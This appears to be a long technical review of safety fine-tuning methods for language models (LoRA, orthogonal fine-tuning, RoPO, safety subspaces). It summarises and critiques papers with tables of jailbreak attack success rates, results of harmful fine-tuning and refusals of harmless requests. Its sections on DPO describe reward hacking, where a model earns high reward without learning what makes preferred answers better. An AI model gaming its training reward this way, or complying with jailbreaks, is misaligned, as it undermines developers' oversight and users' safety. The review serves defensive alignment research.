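Suppose there are two inputs and one output. The right weights are (1, 0) for the base task and (0, 1) for the safety task, and the safety loss for weights (a, b) is s²(b − 1)² + σ²a². Full training ends at (0, 1), so it learns the safety task but erases the base task. The first input is only noise in the safety data, and training removes the old weight to keep that noise out of the output. More generally, Xue and Mirzasoleiman prove that full training ends with a base loss of at least C, the loss of a model that always outputs zero.

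For LoRA they give two bounds. Let d be the stable rank of a task's right matrix, which they call its intrinsic dimension. An adapter whose rank is too low can't learn the safety task:

safety loss ≥ C(1 − r/d_safety)

If the safety task had an intrinsic dimension of 10, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least 90% of the loss. Once r is at least the exact rank of the safety task, r_safety, the safety loss nearly vanishes and the damage to the base task depends on the excess rank:

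base loss ≤ C(r − r_safety)/d_base

plus a term that vanishes as the noise gets weaker. With a rank-1 safety task, a rank-8 adapter and a base task of intrinsic dimension 100, the damage is at most 7% of C. The excess causes damage because the adapter has nothing left to learn about safety, so it reduces the loss further by deleting the strongest directions of the base task.

In simulations with a safety task of intrinsic dimension 1.2, no adapter rank worked well for both tasks when the base task's intrinsic dimension was also 1.2. Only a narrow range of ranks worked well for both when the base task's dimension was 15.5, and a wide range did when it was 118.5.

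The proof of the second bound wrongly assumes that the rank of an update is the sum of the ranks of its parts on the two signal subspaces. In the two-input example, full training makes the update (−1, 1). Its parts, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each have rank one, but so does the whole update. A rank-1 adapter can therefore learn the safety task and erase the base task at once, even though its excess rank is zero and the bound allows almost no damage. The bound holds if the two tasks also use orthogonal output directions. Otherwise, it becomes Cr/d_base, with the whole rank in place of the excess rank. The main conclusion still holds, since a low rank protects an ability that is spread over many directions.

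The theory's more important assumption is that training runs until it converges. In the same example, with s = 1, σ = 0.01 and η = 0.25, each gradient step halves the error in b but shrinks a by only 0.005%. After 20 steps of full training, the error in b is about one in a million and a is still 0.999. Full training would therefore preserve the base task almost perfectly if it stopped once the model had learned the safety task. In this model, training for too long contributes as much to forgetting as having too many free directions.

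The assumption of orthogonal signals is doubtful for real models, since harmful requests and maths problems are both written in ordinary language and share many features.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the theory's prediction that LoRA should fail when the base ability has few dimensions. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without special reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests, and measured its ability with three short language-understanding tests. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and ability. They suggest that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension. But they didn't measure the dimension of either ability, and this model is also much smaller than the others, so its size could have caused the failure.

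### Instruction-tuned models

In October 2025, Mou and colleagues found that LoRA worked well on larger instruction-tuned models, which makes it less likely that instruction following itself was the problem. They used the 4,000 jailbreak prompts described in the first section, with safe answers for SFT and pairs of safe and unsafe answers for DPO. The "mixed" runs add 12,000 general examples. The attack success rate is measured on WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic jailbreaks. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

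| Model and training | Attack success rate | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before | 40.05 | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 |
| Full SFT | 0.05 | 6.64 | 67.22 | 60.4 |
| Full SFT, mixed | 16.25 | 6.80 | 68.84 | 61.4 |
| LoRA SFT | 7.80 | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 |
| Full DPO | 15.95 | 7.64 | 69.98 | 66.4 |
| LoRA DPO | 29.40 | 7.71 | 70.20 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before | 18.30 | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 |
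| Full SFT | 0.05 | 6.06 | 9.34 | 32.6 |
| Full SFT, mixed | 15.30 | 7.10 | 63.41 | 42.0 |
| LoRA SFT | 0.45 | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 |
| Full DPO | 6.45 | 7.37 | 11.83 | 45.8 |
| LoRA DPO | 11.15 | 7.58 | 54.40 | 46.2 |
| Mistral-7B before | 56.70 | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 |
| Full SFT | 0.00 | 3.08 | 6.25 | 0.4 |
| Full SFT, mixed | 29.35 | 5.83 | 55.50 | 14.4 |
| LoRA SFT | 7.15 | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 |
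| Full DPO | 0.05 | 2.04 | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| LoRA DPO | 40.00 | 6.53 | 55.12 | 11.8 |

The SFT results on Llama are the best evidence for LoRA. The two methods made the model almost equally safe, but full training lowered its MATH-500 score by 13 points and LoRA by only 0.2. The comparison was also fairer than in the reasoning experiments, because LoRA's learning rate was ten times as high as full training's (0.00001 against 0.000001). On Qwen and Mistral, the attack success rate was still 7% to 8% after LoRA, while full training brought it almost to zero, so some of LoRA's advantage there may come from a weaker edit.

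That problem is worse for DPO, where LoRA preserved nearly all of Mistral's ability but lowered the attack success rate only from 56.70% to 40.00%. Full fine-tuning, stopped early at the same level of safety, might have preserved the model's abilities too.

As with full SFT, Llama's low MMLU score after full DPO makes the damage look worse than it was, since its MATH-500 score stayed at 45.8 and its MT-Bench score hardly changed. The model probably no longer began its replies with the letter that the scorer requires.

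Other researchers report worse results. Sun and colleagues found that LoRA did poorly when they compared it with OGPSA. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe LoRA as consistently worse than full training on safety tests.

The best rank also varies. Mou and colleagues found that rank had only a slight effect, though very large ranks weakened the safety gains and very small ones reduced general ability more. Their best result for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct came at rank 16, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed only rank 1 for a reasoning model of the same size. The tests may explain the difference, since recognising many styles of jailbreak could take more directions than refusing a plainly worded harmful request, which could take just one.

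### Patching in rounds

Developers usually find new attacks after each round of safety training. Mou and colleagues simulated this by splitting the fifteen attack styles in their data into three groups and training on them in successive rounds. They compared LoRA SFT with full DPO.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, LoRA SFT: attack success rate | 40.05 | 32.55 | 21.70 | 14.55 |
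| Qwen, full DPO: attack success rate | 40.05 | 33.45 | 22.90 | 21.35 |
| Llama, LoRA SFT: attack success rate | 18.30 | 10.80 | 5.75 | 1.50 |
| Llama, full DPO: attack success rate | 18.30 | 12.30 | 10.70 | 8.65 |
| Qwen, LoRA SFT: MMLU | 70.43 | 70.18 | 70.00 | 69.83 |
| Qwen, full DPO: MMLU | 70.43 | 70.15 | 70.17 | 69.75 |
| Llama, LoRA SFT: MMLU | 54.48 | 54.06 | 53.54 | 53.70 |
| Llama, full DPO: MMLU | 54.48 | 53.26 | 52.87 | 44.65 |

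LoRA made the models steadily safer with little harm to their capabilities, though Llama's MT-Bench score gradually fell from 7.43 to 7.16. The comparison with full training is weak because it changes the loss function as well as the constraint, and SFT gave larger safety gains than DPO in all of the earlier experiments. Llama's MMLU score fell after the third round of DPO, but this may also be due to answer format, since its MATH-500 score rose to 47.6. The attacks came from a fixed collection, whereas real attackers would adapt to each patch.

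Three rounds may also be too few to reveal accumulated damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. LoRA models lost performance on earlier tasks much faster than fully fine-tuned models, and those with the lowest ranks lost the most. Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend keeping adapters separate, which would also let a developer detach a faulty safety patch.

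### Do adapters avoid the old directions?

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's results to its update being nearly orthogonal to the original weights. For each matrix, they compare the eight leading input directions of the update with those of the original weights and take the largest similarity, where 0 means orthogonal and 1 means identical. Even for the matrices with the most overlap, LoRA's similarity was typically below 0.1, while full training's was generally above 0.4. Yet LoRA's updates were larger than full training's in most layers. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace where it doesn't interfere with what the model already does.

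They split an input into a part x₀ that the old weights use and a part x_Δ that the update uses, and argue that W₀x_Δ and ΔWx₀ are then both close to zero. But the old weights still act on x_Δ through the thousands of input directions that the measurement leaves out.

A similarity below 0.1 is also close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical similarity of 1/64, or about 0.016. An 8B Llama model has 224 of these matrices, with 64 comparisons for each, and the largest similarity among them would be about 0.06 if the directions were random. LoRA's input directions come from the rows of A, which start out random. With the usual starting values, the entries of A are at most about 0.016 in magnitude. Adam changes each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, here 0.00001, so A may still be mostly random after a few hundred steps.

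But chance may not explain everything. Mou and colleagues also trained adapters on 4,000 examples of code and 4,000 of finance. These adapters overlapped more with the old weights than the safety adapter did, and they damaged general ability more. Their measurements of the model's internal activity are more persuasive because they use real text. LoRA training changed this activity less than full training did on harmless instructions, but more on jailbreaks.

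Making adapters more orthogonal to the original weights has helped only a little. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA updates overlapped slightly less with those weights than full-training updates did. Penalizing the overlap during training made no clear difference. They then removed the original weights' 64 leading input and output directions from a finished rank-4 update. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up what remained by as much as 25%. The resulting model did better than plain LoRA on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other. If overlap with the leading directions caused most of the damage, removing it should have helped more consistently.

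New directions can even cause the damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues found "intruder dimensions" among the singular vectors of the whole matrix after training. These are strong output directions that resemble none the matrix had before. LoRA produced many of them, while full training produced almost none. The number of intruder dimensions correlated with how much the model forgot, at 0.97 in one set of runs and 0.59 for a Llama model.

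They then tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting by shrinking the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama model trained on maths, reducing it to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Shrinking old directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. LoRA still usually forgot less than full training, except at high learning rates or over several tasks. These experiments cover maths, code and text classification, not refusals, but they show that a direction can be nearly orthogonal to each old one and still interfere with them. In 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture of all the old directions has a cosine similarity of only 1/64 with each.

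### Starting from safety-critical singular vectors

If low rank alone doesn't pick harmless directions, a developer could try to choose them before training. Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, do this in four steps:

1. Run the model on safety data and record the outputs of each weight matrix. Find the 128 main directions of those outputs and build the projection Π_s onto them. Build Π_u the same way from ordinary instructions.
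2. Take the singular value decomposition of the matrix, W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ is an output direction and vᵢ is an input direction.
3. Score each output direction by how much of it lies in the safety subspace, minus how much lies in the ordinary one: scoreᵢ = uᵢᵀΠ_s uᵢ − uᵢᵀΠ_u uᵢ.
4. Take the k directions with the highest scores and start the adapter as ΔW = U_k diag(σ_k)V_kᵀ, with every entry of σ_k set to zero.

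In the running example, the singular vectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Suppose outputs on ordinary text lie along (1, 1) and outputs on safety data lie along (0, 1). The first singular vector scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the second scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the adapter starts from (1, −1)/√2.

The subtraction, like Wei and colleagues' set difference, excludes directions that matter for both purposes. But the score depends only on outputs, so ordinary inputs can also activate a selected direction. Training starts from the selected vectors but can change U_k and V_k, so the edit can move outside the chosen directions. NB-LoRA avoids this by keeping its basis fixed.

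Gu and colleagues applied this to three existing methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ReFAT trains the model to refuse even when its internal signs of refusal are removed, and CAT trains it against small harmful changes to its input vectors. The third method is circuit breakers, which Zhao and colleagues compared with SN-Tune. The training data included 5,000 ordinary conversations and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The attack success rate is an average over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, and an attack counts as successful if any of ten tries works.

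| Training | Attack success rate | MT-Bench | IFEval | GSM8K | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 7.91 | 76.15 | 75.44 | 98 |
| ReFAT, plain LoRA | 12.3 | 7.59 | 74.30 | 73.84 | 98 |
| ReFAT, chosen vectors | 9.7 | 7.96 | 75.60 | 75.54 | 98 |
| CAT, plain LoRA | 19.1 | 5.21 | 52.31 | 51.90 | 70 |
| CAT, chosen vectors | 10.2 | 7.58 | 64.88 | 73.69 | 93 |
| Circuit breakers, plain LoRA | 2.6 | 7.92 | 75.97 | 75.74 | 84 |
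| Circuit breakers, chosen vectors | 2.5 | 7.92 | 77.63 | 75.66 | 96 |

The chosen vectors improved all three methods in different ways. For circuit breakers, the main gain was fewer refusals of harmless requests. For CAT, the new starting point prevented most of the severe loss of general ability, though the model still scored 11 points below the original on instruction following (IFEval). The vectors also improved ReFAT when it was applied to a Mistral and a Gemma model.

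Control experiments suggest that the choice of vectors mattered less than these results imply. For CAT, the average of the four ability scores was 56.58 with plain LoRA, 76.38 with randomly chosen singular vectors and 76.84 with the safety-critical ones, so almost all of the gain came from the form of the adapter. For ReFAT, random vectors lowered the attack success rate from 12.3% to 10.6%, which was most of the reduction achieved with safety-critical vectors (to 9.7%). They produced only a quarter of the gain in ability, where the scores were 80.51 with plain LoRA, 80.93 with random vectors and 82.18 with safety-critical ones. The safety comparison for CAT is unreliable because the paper reports identical results on all seven kinds of request for random vectors and for those with the largest singular values, probably because one row was copied by mistake.

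Changing the selection data also had little effect on attack success or ability. When Gu and colleagues added a second safety dataset, 40% of the selected vectors changed, but the attack success rate rose only from 9.7% to 9.9% and average ability fell only from 82.18 to 81.84.

Raising the rank from 8 to 128 did help against jailbreaks. The success rate of GCG, an automated attack similar to I-GCG, fell from 25.0% to 8.5%, while ability stayed about the same. The drop supports the idea that jailbreaks need more directions than plain requests. The stable ability fits poorly with the theory that excess rank damages ability, although the ordinary conversations in the training data may have limited the damage.

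Gu and colleagues' method can also set the rank separately for each matrix, by adding vectors in order of score until the vectors account for 10% of the total positive score. For ReFAT, this reduced the adapter from 640 to 190 megabytes with similar results. The rule gave more directions to the feed-forward matrices than to the attention matrices, which agrees with the other placement studies. But it gave more to the early layers than to the middle ones, where Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best results, so a layer with many safety-related directions may not be the best place to train.

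Wang and colleagues choose the starting columns of B with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, each ideally standing for one concept. They use the directions of the features that differ most between safe and unsafe answers. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than full training, while training 0.19% of the parameters.

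The paper also proves that finding safety directions without the autoencoder leaves an error of √(r − 1), however much data is available. But the method it analyses takes the difference between the average activity on safe and unsafe answers, which gives a single vector. A single vector can't span a subspace with several dimensions, so the theorem doesn't rule out methods that look for several directions at once.

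*Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten LoRA methods with carefully tuned learning rates and found that plain LoRA often did as well as the variants. Wang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their adapter methods, so some of the advantage these starting points showed over plain LoRA may disappear with tuning.

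## Orthogonal fine-tuning: rotating weights

A LoRA adapter limits how many directions an update can use, but it can change the angles between a layer's neurons. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) keeps those angles fixed by training only a rotation R of the original weight matrix W₀, so the new weights are W = RW₀. As before, each column of W is one neuron and the layer's output is Wᵀx.

### Building the rotation

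If training adjusted the entries of R directly, R would soon stop being a rotation. Qiu and colleagues therefore train another matrix, Q, and compute R from it with the Cayley transform:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹

Q is skew-symmetric (Qᵀ = −Q), so transposing swaps I + Q and I − Q, and the factors in RᵀR cancel, leaving I. With two inputs, Q = [0 −q; q 0] has one free number, q, and R rotates every neuron by the angle θ for which tan(θ/2) = q. If q = 0.0875, the angle is 10 degrees.

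Training starts from Q = 0, which leaves the model unchanged. Every skew-symmetric Q gives an exact rotation, so Adam's rescaling can't break this constraint, although it can break a gradient projection. The transform can't produce reflections, but Qiu and colleagues found that this made no difference in practice.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs, Q has about 8.4 million free entries, half as many as a square weight matrix of that size. OFT reduces this number by splitting the inputs into groups and rotating each group separately, which makes R block-diagonal. Groups of 32 need 63,488 parameters, slightly fewer than a rank-8 LoRA adapter. But each input can then mix only with the 31 others in its group.

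*Parameter-Efficient Orthogonal Finetuning via Butterfly Factorization* (2023) removes that restriction with BOFT, which multiplies several sparse rotations that group the inputs differently. With four inputs, the first rotation could mix 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, and the second could mix 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, so that every input can affect every other. For d inputs, groups of size b and m sparse rotations, BOFT has (b − 1)dm/2 degrees of freedom, according to *Parameter-efficient neural computing with programmable photonic meshes* (2026). With pairs, each sparse rotation doubles the number of inputs that can mix, so mixing all of 4,096 inputs takes 12 sparse rotations and 24,576 parameters. BOFT trains slightly more slowly than OFT.

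### Hyperspherical energy

Qiu and colleagues measure how a layer's neurons are arranged by their hyperspherical energy. They scale each neuron wᵢ to length one, call the result ŵᵢ, and add up the inverse distances between all pairs:

HE(W) = Σ 1/‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖, over all i ≠ j

The formula resembles the one for the energy of electric charges on a sphere, so its value falls as the neurons spread out more evenly. The two neurons of W₀ = [2 1; 1 2] are about 0.63 apart after scaling to unit length, so the energy is 2/0.63, or about 3.2.

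A shared rotation leaves the energy unchanged because it preserves every distance: ‖Rŵᵢ − Rŵⱼ‖ = ‖R(ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ)‖ = ‖ŵᵢ − ŵⱼ‖. Changing a neuron's length has no effect either, since the formula uses only directions. Qiu and colleagues also tried a version of OFT that trains a scaling factor for each neuron and found it generally better. Constant energy doesn't guarantee constant angles, since some angles can shrink while others grow to compensate.

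### What a rotation preserves

If OFT rotates the neuron (1, 0) by 10 degrees, it becomes (0.985, 0.174). Its output for the input (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.985, and its output for (0, 1) rises from 0 to 0.174. The same rotation turns a second neuron, (0, 1), into (−0.174, 0.985), so the two neurons remain at right angles even though their outputs have changed.

OFT therefore protects the model differently than null-space projection does. If ordinary text produced the input (0, 1), a null-space projector would keep the first neuron's output at exactly zero. With OFT, that output grows roughly in proportion to the rotation angle, so OFT doesn't protect ordinary outputs even to first order. It also doesn't protect the loss on general text.

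Rearranging the formula shows what OFT does preserve:

(RW₀)ᵀx = W₀ᵀ(Rᵀx)

The new layer gives the same output for x as the old layer gave for the rotated input Rᵀx. It can still produce the same outputs as before, but for different inputs. The input directions rotate, while the singular values and output directions stay the same. OFT therefore can't create intruder dimensions, the new output directions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting in LoRA models.

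Rotating the input directions may itself do damage. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that large rotations of a model's leading singular directions are associated with worse performance outside the training domain, and argues for preserving those directions, which OFT leaves free to rotate.

The update equals (R − I)W₀. For a 10-degree rotation in two dimensions, R − I = [−0.015 −0.174; 0.174 −0.015], which has full rank. Arguments that low rank protects general ability therefore don't apply to OFT unless the rotation leaves most directions fixed.

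Qiu and colleagues also propose a constrained version, COFT, which keeps ‖R − I‖ below a chosen limit ε. This limits how far any output can move, but it applies equally to harmful and harmless inputs, so it restrains the whole edit much as a KL penalty does. A more selective option would require QK = 0 for the recorded inputs K. Then RᵀK = K, so the edit would exactly preserve the layer's outputs on those inputs as well as the angles, though it would have fewer directions left to rotate.

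### Evidence that angles matter

The case for OFT depends on whether the angles between neurons encode what a model has learned. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct pictures of flowers. They then replaced each neuron's output with the cosine of the angle between the neuron and its input, and the network still reconstructed the pictures almost perfectly. When they used only magnitudes, reconstruction failed. But the experiment tested the angles between neurons and their inputs, which OFT changes, rather than the angles between neurons.

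A more relevant experiment removed the orthogonality requirement while training an image generator to follow outlines and similar guides. The model no longer produced realistic images. But without the requirement, R can stretch the neurons as well as change the angles between them, so either change could have caused the failure.

OFT trained image generators stably. After 2,000 steps of training on a few pictures of one subject, ordinary fine-tuning produced collapsed images and OFT did not. In generating faces in a given pose, OFT reached LoRA's final accuracy in 8 passes over the data instead of 20.

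For language models, *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) found a counterexample to the idea that preserving angles preserves ability. It compares LoRA with PiSSA, a variant that starts from the leading singular vectors of the original weights. With the largest adapters on a Llama model, PiSSA changed the hyperspherical energy and the angles less than LoRA did, but it raised the loss on general text more, by an average of 0.0646 compared with 0.0487 for LoRA. The angles may still matter, but they don't reliably indicate what a model has forgotten.

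### Scaling up to large language models

The original OFT was too slow and used too much memory for large models. It computes RW₀ before applying the result to an input, which takes about nd² multiplications for a layer with d inputs and n neurons. *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OFTv2, which rotates the input first and then applies the old matrix. This gives the same output with about nd + d² multiplications per input vector.

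OFTv2 also avoids the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform by using the first few terms of a series:

(I − Q)⁻¹ ≈ I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵏ

The series converges if Q is small enough, which it usually is because Q starts at zero. Truncating the series makes R only approximately a rotation. In the 10-degree example, stopping after the Q term makes every neuron 0.8% too long, and including the Q² term reduces the error in length to less than one part in a million.

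Qiu and colleagues report that OFTv2 trains up to ten times as fast as the original OFT, although their measurement on Qwen2.5-7B shows a threefold gain. Memory use also fell to about a third. The 7B model was the largest in the Qwen2.5 series that the original OFT could train on one 80-gigabyte processor. They tested OFTv2's memory use on models with up to 72 billion parameters and its accuracy on models with up to 32 billion. At 72 billion, it needs about as much memory as LoRA. OFTv2 is still slower than LoRA at full precision (15 minutes against 12 on Llama-2-7B), but slightly faster when the frozen weights are compressed to four bits.

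The accuracy results are weak evidence about retention. The compressed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 36.6 on OlympiadBench before training on worked maths solutions, 37.6 after training with OFTv2, and 19.7 after training with LoRA. Since LoRA training on maths made the model much worse at maths, the LoRA run was probably unstable or badly tuned.

### RoPO and the side effects of DPO

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoPO, the closest test of OFT on alignment training. RoPO is meant to prevent reward hacking in DPO, where the model earns a high training reward without learning what makes the preferred answers better.

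Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.2. The preferred answer's probability can rise at most fivefold, to 1, but the rejected answer's can fall a thousandfold, so the easiest way to lower the DPO loss is to suppress the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues attribute the problem to this limit. It can't be the whole explanation, because a real answer of several hundred tokens has a probability far below 1 and can rise much more than fivefold. But they did find on held-out data that DPO suppressed rejected answers more than preferred ones.

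DPO can also suppress the good features of rejected answers. An earlier version of the work, *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), suggests that DPO makes answers too long because it suppresses the marker that ends an answer.

Yang and colleagues attribute the damage to neuron collapse, in which neurons crowd into similar directions. In the layers they examined, hyperspherical energy fell during supervised fine-tuning and rose during DPO. It rose more when they weakened DPO's KL penalty, but this is only a correlation, since a weaker penalty allows larger changes of every kind. They also treat the fall in energy during supervised fine-tuning as a sign of learning, so a constraint that keeps the energy fixed could block useful changes as well as harmful ones.

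RoPO keeps the DPO loss but trains only a shared rotation and a length for each neuron. It applies them to the attention query and value matrices. The rotation combines two reflections of the whole space with small rotations of neighbouring pairs of coordinates. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, RoPO has 16,383 trainable parameters, about half as many as a rank-4 LoRA adapter.

The paper wrongly claims that the pairwise rotations alone can turn any vector into any other of the same length. There are only two rounds of these rotations, so a vector along the first coordinate can never reach the fourth. The two reflections let vectors reach more distant coordinates, but the combination still covers only a tiny part of the rotations that full OFT allows.

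### RoPO's results

Yang and colleagues first trained base models on ordinary conversations with SFT, then trained them on UltraFeedback with each preference method. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares each answer with GPT-4's. The win rate includes a correction for length. SamPO modifies DPO to remove its bias towards long answers.

| Training | Mistral-7B: win rate | Mistral-7B: length | Llama-2-13B: win rate | Llama-2-13B: length |
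|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.5 | 790 | 2.3 | 1,093 |
| DPO | 9.7 | 1,347 | 8.0 | 1,379 |
| DPO, stronger KL penalty | 8.1 | 1,194 | 4.7 | 1,263 |
| DPO with LoRA | 6.2 | 962 | 5.1 | 1,267 |
| SamPO | 11.2 | 1,156 | 7.4 | 1,308 |
| RoPO | 11.4 | 1,042 | 8.9 | 1,336 |

RoPO had the highest win rate on both models, but it led the runner-up by only 0.2 points on Mistral and 0.5 on Llama, where SimPO came second with 8.4. RoPO shortened answers considerably on Mistral but hardly at all on Llama.

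Mistral's larger gain on MT-Bench, where it scored 24.0 with RoPO and 14.8 with DPO, came mostly from the score's length adjustment. The score multiplies the win rate by the ratio of GPT-4's answer length to the model's, so shorter answers score higher at the same win rate. Undoing the adjustment with the average lengths (970 for RoPO and 1,591 for DPO) makes the two win rates almost equal. On Llama-2-13B, the lengths were similar (1,177 and 1,211) and RoPO still led by 22.4 to 15.0, so the improvement there was mostly in quality.

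RoPO's lead over its best competitor also differs between versions of the paper. The abstract in the conference record by Yang and colleagues gives a lead of up to 3.27 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.2 to 7.5 on MT-Bench. The full text, which the results above come from, gives 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.9 to 4.0 on MT-Bench, perhaps because it includes stronger competitors.

RoPO's answers were also more varied than DPO's. In the 2024 version, they scored about 6 points higher on average on a diversity measure based on the share of word sequences that don't repeat. Part of this gain probably comes from length, since longer answers tend to repeat more sequences.

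To test how well a model retains knowledge, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on eight commonsense question sets, where it averaged 85.0%, and then gave it chat and preference training. Its average was then 85.4% with RoPO, 85.0% with DPO with LoRA, 83.8% with ordinary DPO, and about 70% with some other preference methods. In another test, DPO on maths problems lowered accuracy on ARC from 58.9% to 57.2%, while RoPO lowered it only to 58.7%. Both methods reached 77.3% on the maths benchmark GSM8K.

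RoPO preserved knowledge well in these tests, but DPO caused little knowledge loss to begin with, and LoRA also prevented most of that loss. Some of the larger losses also involve answer format, as Yang and colleagues found models that wrote out the content of an option instead of choosing it, or replied that they didn't know. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that when developers choose settings for retention as well as new learning, supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than earlier work reported. The same may be true of DPO.

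### How much the rotation contributed

Yang and colleagues' training curves suggest that RoPO's smaller change to the model's outputs doesn't fully explain its results. RoPO moved the model's output probabilities about as little as DPO did with a stronger KL penalty, yet it distinguished preferred from rejected answers about as well as ordinary DPO. Its win rates were also higher than those of the stronger-penalty runs.

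DoRA is also a useful comparison because it trains each neuron's length separately, as RoPO does, but changes the directions with a low-rank update that doesn't preserve angles. On Llama-3-8B, DoRA scored 20.7 on MT-Bench, against 28.3 for RoPO, despite having about twice as many trainable parameters. But the two methods used very different learning rates (0.00002 for DoRA and 0.001 for RoPO), and Yang and colleagues don't report the size of either update.

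Removing parts of the rotation also lowered the MT-Bench score on Llama-3-8B, to 16.8 without the two reflections and to 22.6 without the pairwise rotations. Both reduced versions still preserve every angle, so these drops show that the model needs enough freedom to learn, but they don't test whether preserving angles helps.

The best test of whether the angles matter is in the 2024 version, which used a slightly different rotation. Yang and colleagues multiplied the weight matrix by the rotation on the other side, which changes the angles between neurons but keeps the number of parameters the same. Length-adjusted win rates fell by 2.5 points on average over two models and three benchmarks, with drops ranging from 0.1 to 4.7 points. Removing the trainable neuron lengths lowered win rates more, by about 5.4 points on average, although the model still preserved every angle.

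Preserving the angles seems to help, but it accounts for only part of RoPO's advantage. The 2.5-point effect could also have another cause, since moving the rotation to the other side of the matrix changes whether it acts on the layer's inputs or outputs. This ablation also measures only answer quality. Comparing retained knowledge after updates of equal size would better test whether preserving the angles protects what the model already knows.

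### No direct test on refusals

No published study appears to have used OFT, BOFT or RoPO to train a model to refuse harmful requests or to be harmless. Kim and colleagues, who review methods for preserving safety, describe orthogonal fine-tuning as part of a line of work "not focused on safety". The evidence for using OFT in safety edits therefore comes from work on preference tuning and general retention.

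That evidence may not apply to refusals. UltraFeedback mostly rewards better chat answers, whereas refusal training has to change how the model responds to harmful requests without changing how it responds to similar harmless ones. OFT applies the same rotation to every input, so the layer can treat the two kinds of request differently only if they already differ along the directions being rotated.

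Mou and colleagues' preference pairs would make a good first test of RoPO. On Mistral-7B, ordinary DPO with those pairs did much more damage than Yang and colleagues saw, and LoRA avoided the damage but left the model vulnerable to many jailbreaks. RoPO would clearly improve on both if it made the model as safe as ordinary DPO did and preserved its abilities as well as LoRA did.

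## Whether safety and capability occupy separate directions

Every constraint described so far assumes that changing a model's weights can alter its safety without affecting its other abilities. In the strong version of this assumption, safety has its own subspace, which general abilities don't use. In the weaker version, some directions affect safety much more than ability. Most constraints need only the weaker version. Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning models that were already safe, so it applies only indirectly to safety edits.

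### Looking for a safety-only subspace

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. They built candidate subspaces from two kinds of update. The alignment update is the difference in weights between a developer's released chat model and its base model. The safety update is the change in the base model's weights after they fine-tuned it only on safe answers. They took the singular value decomposition of each update and kept the k leading output directions, U_k, which give the projection P_k = U_kU_kᵀ.

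They then fine-tuned the aligned and safety-tuned models on 20,000 maths problems, 4,000 harmful answers, or a mixture with 20% harmful data. Afterwards, they either kept only the part of the new update inside the candidate subspace, P_kΔW, or removed that part. For comparison, they repeated this with k singular vectors picked at random from the same alignment or safety update, and with directions from a random matrix.

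The energy-kept ratio measures how much of an update lies in a subspace:

E = ‖P_kΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If P = [1 0; 0 0] and ΔW = [2 3; 1 4], the projection keeps [2 3; 0 0], and the ratio is 13/30, or 43%. If harmful training used a special safety subspace, harmful updates would have a higher ratio there than useful ones. They didn't. For both kinds of update, the ratio rose in proportion to k, and it was about the same in the candidate subspaces as in the random ones.

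But the leading directions did have larger effects on behaviour. The table shows results for the aligned models when Ponkshe and colleagues kept a quarter of the directions. Maths is accuracy on GSM8K after maths training, and harm is a judge's score from 1 to 5 after harmful training. The random quarter comes from the same alignment update.

| Model | Maths: before → full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harm: before → full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
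|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
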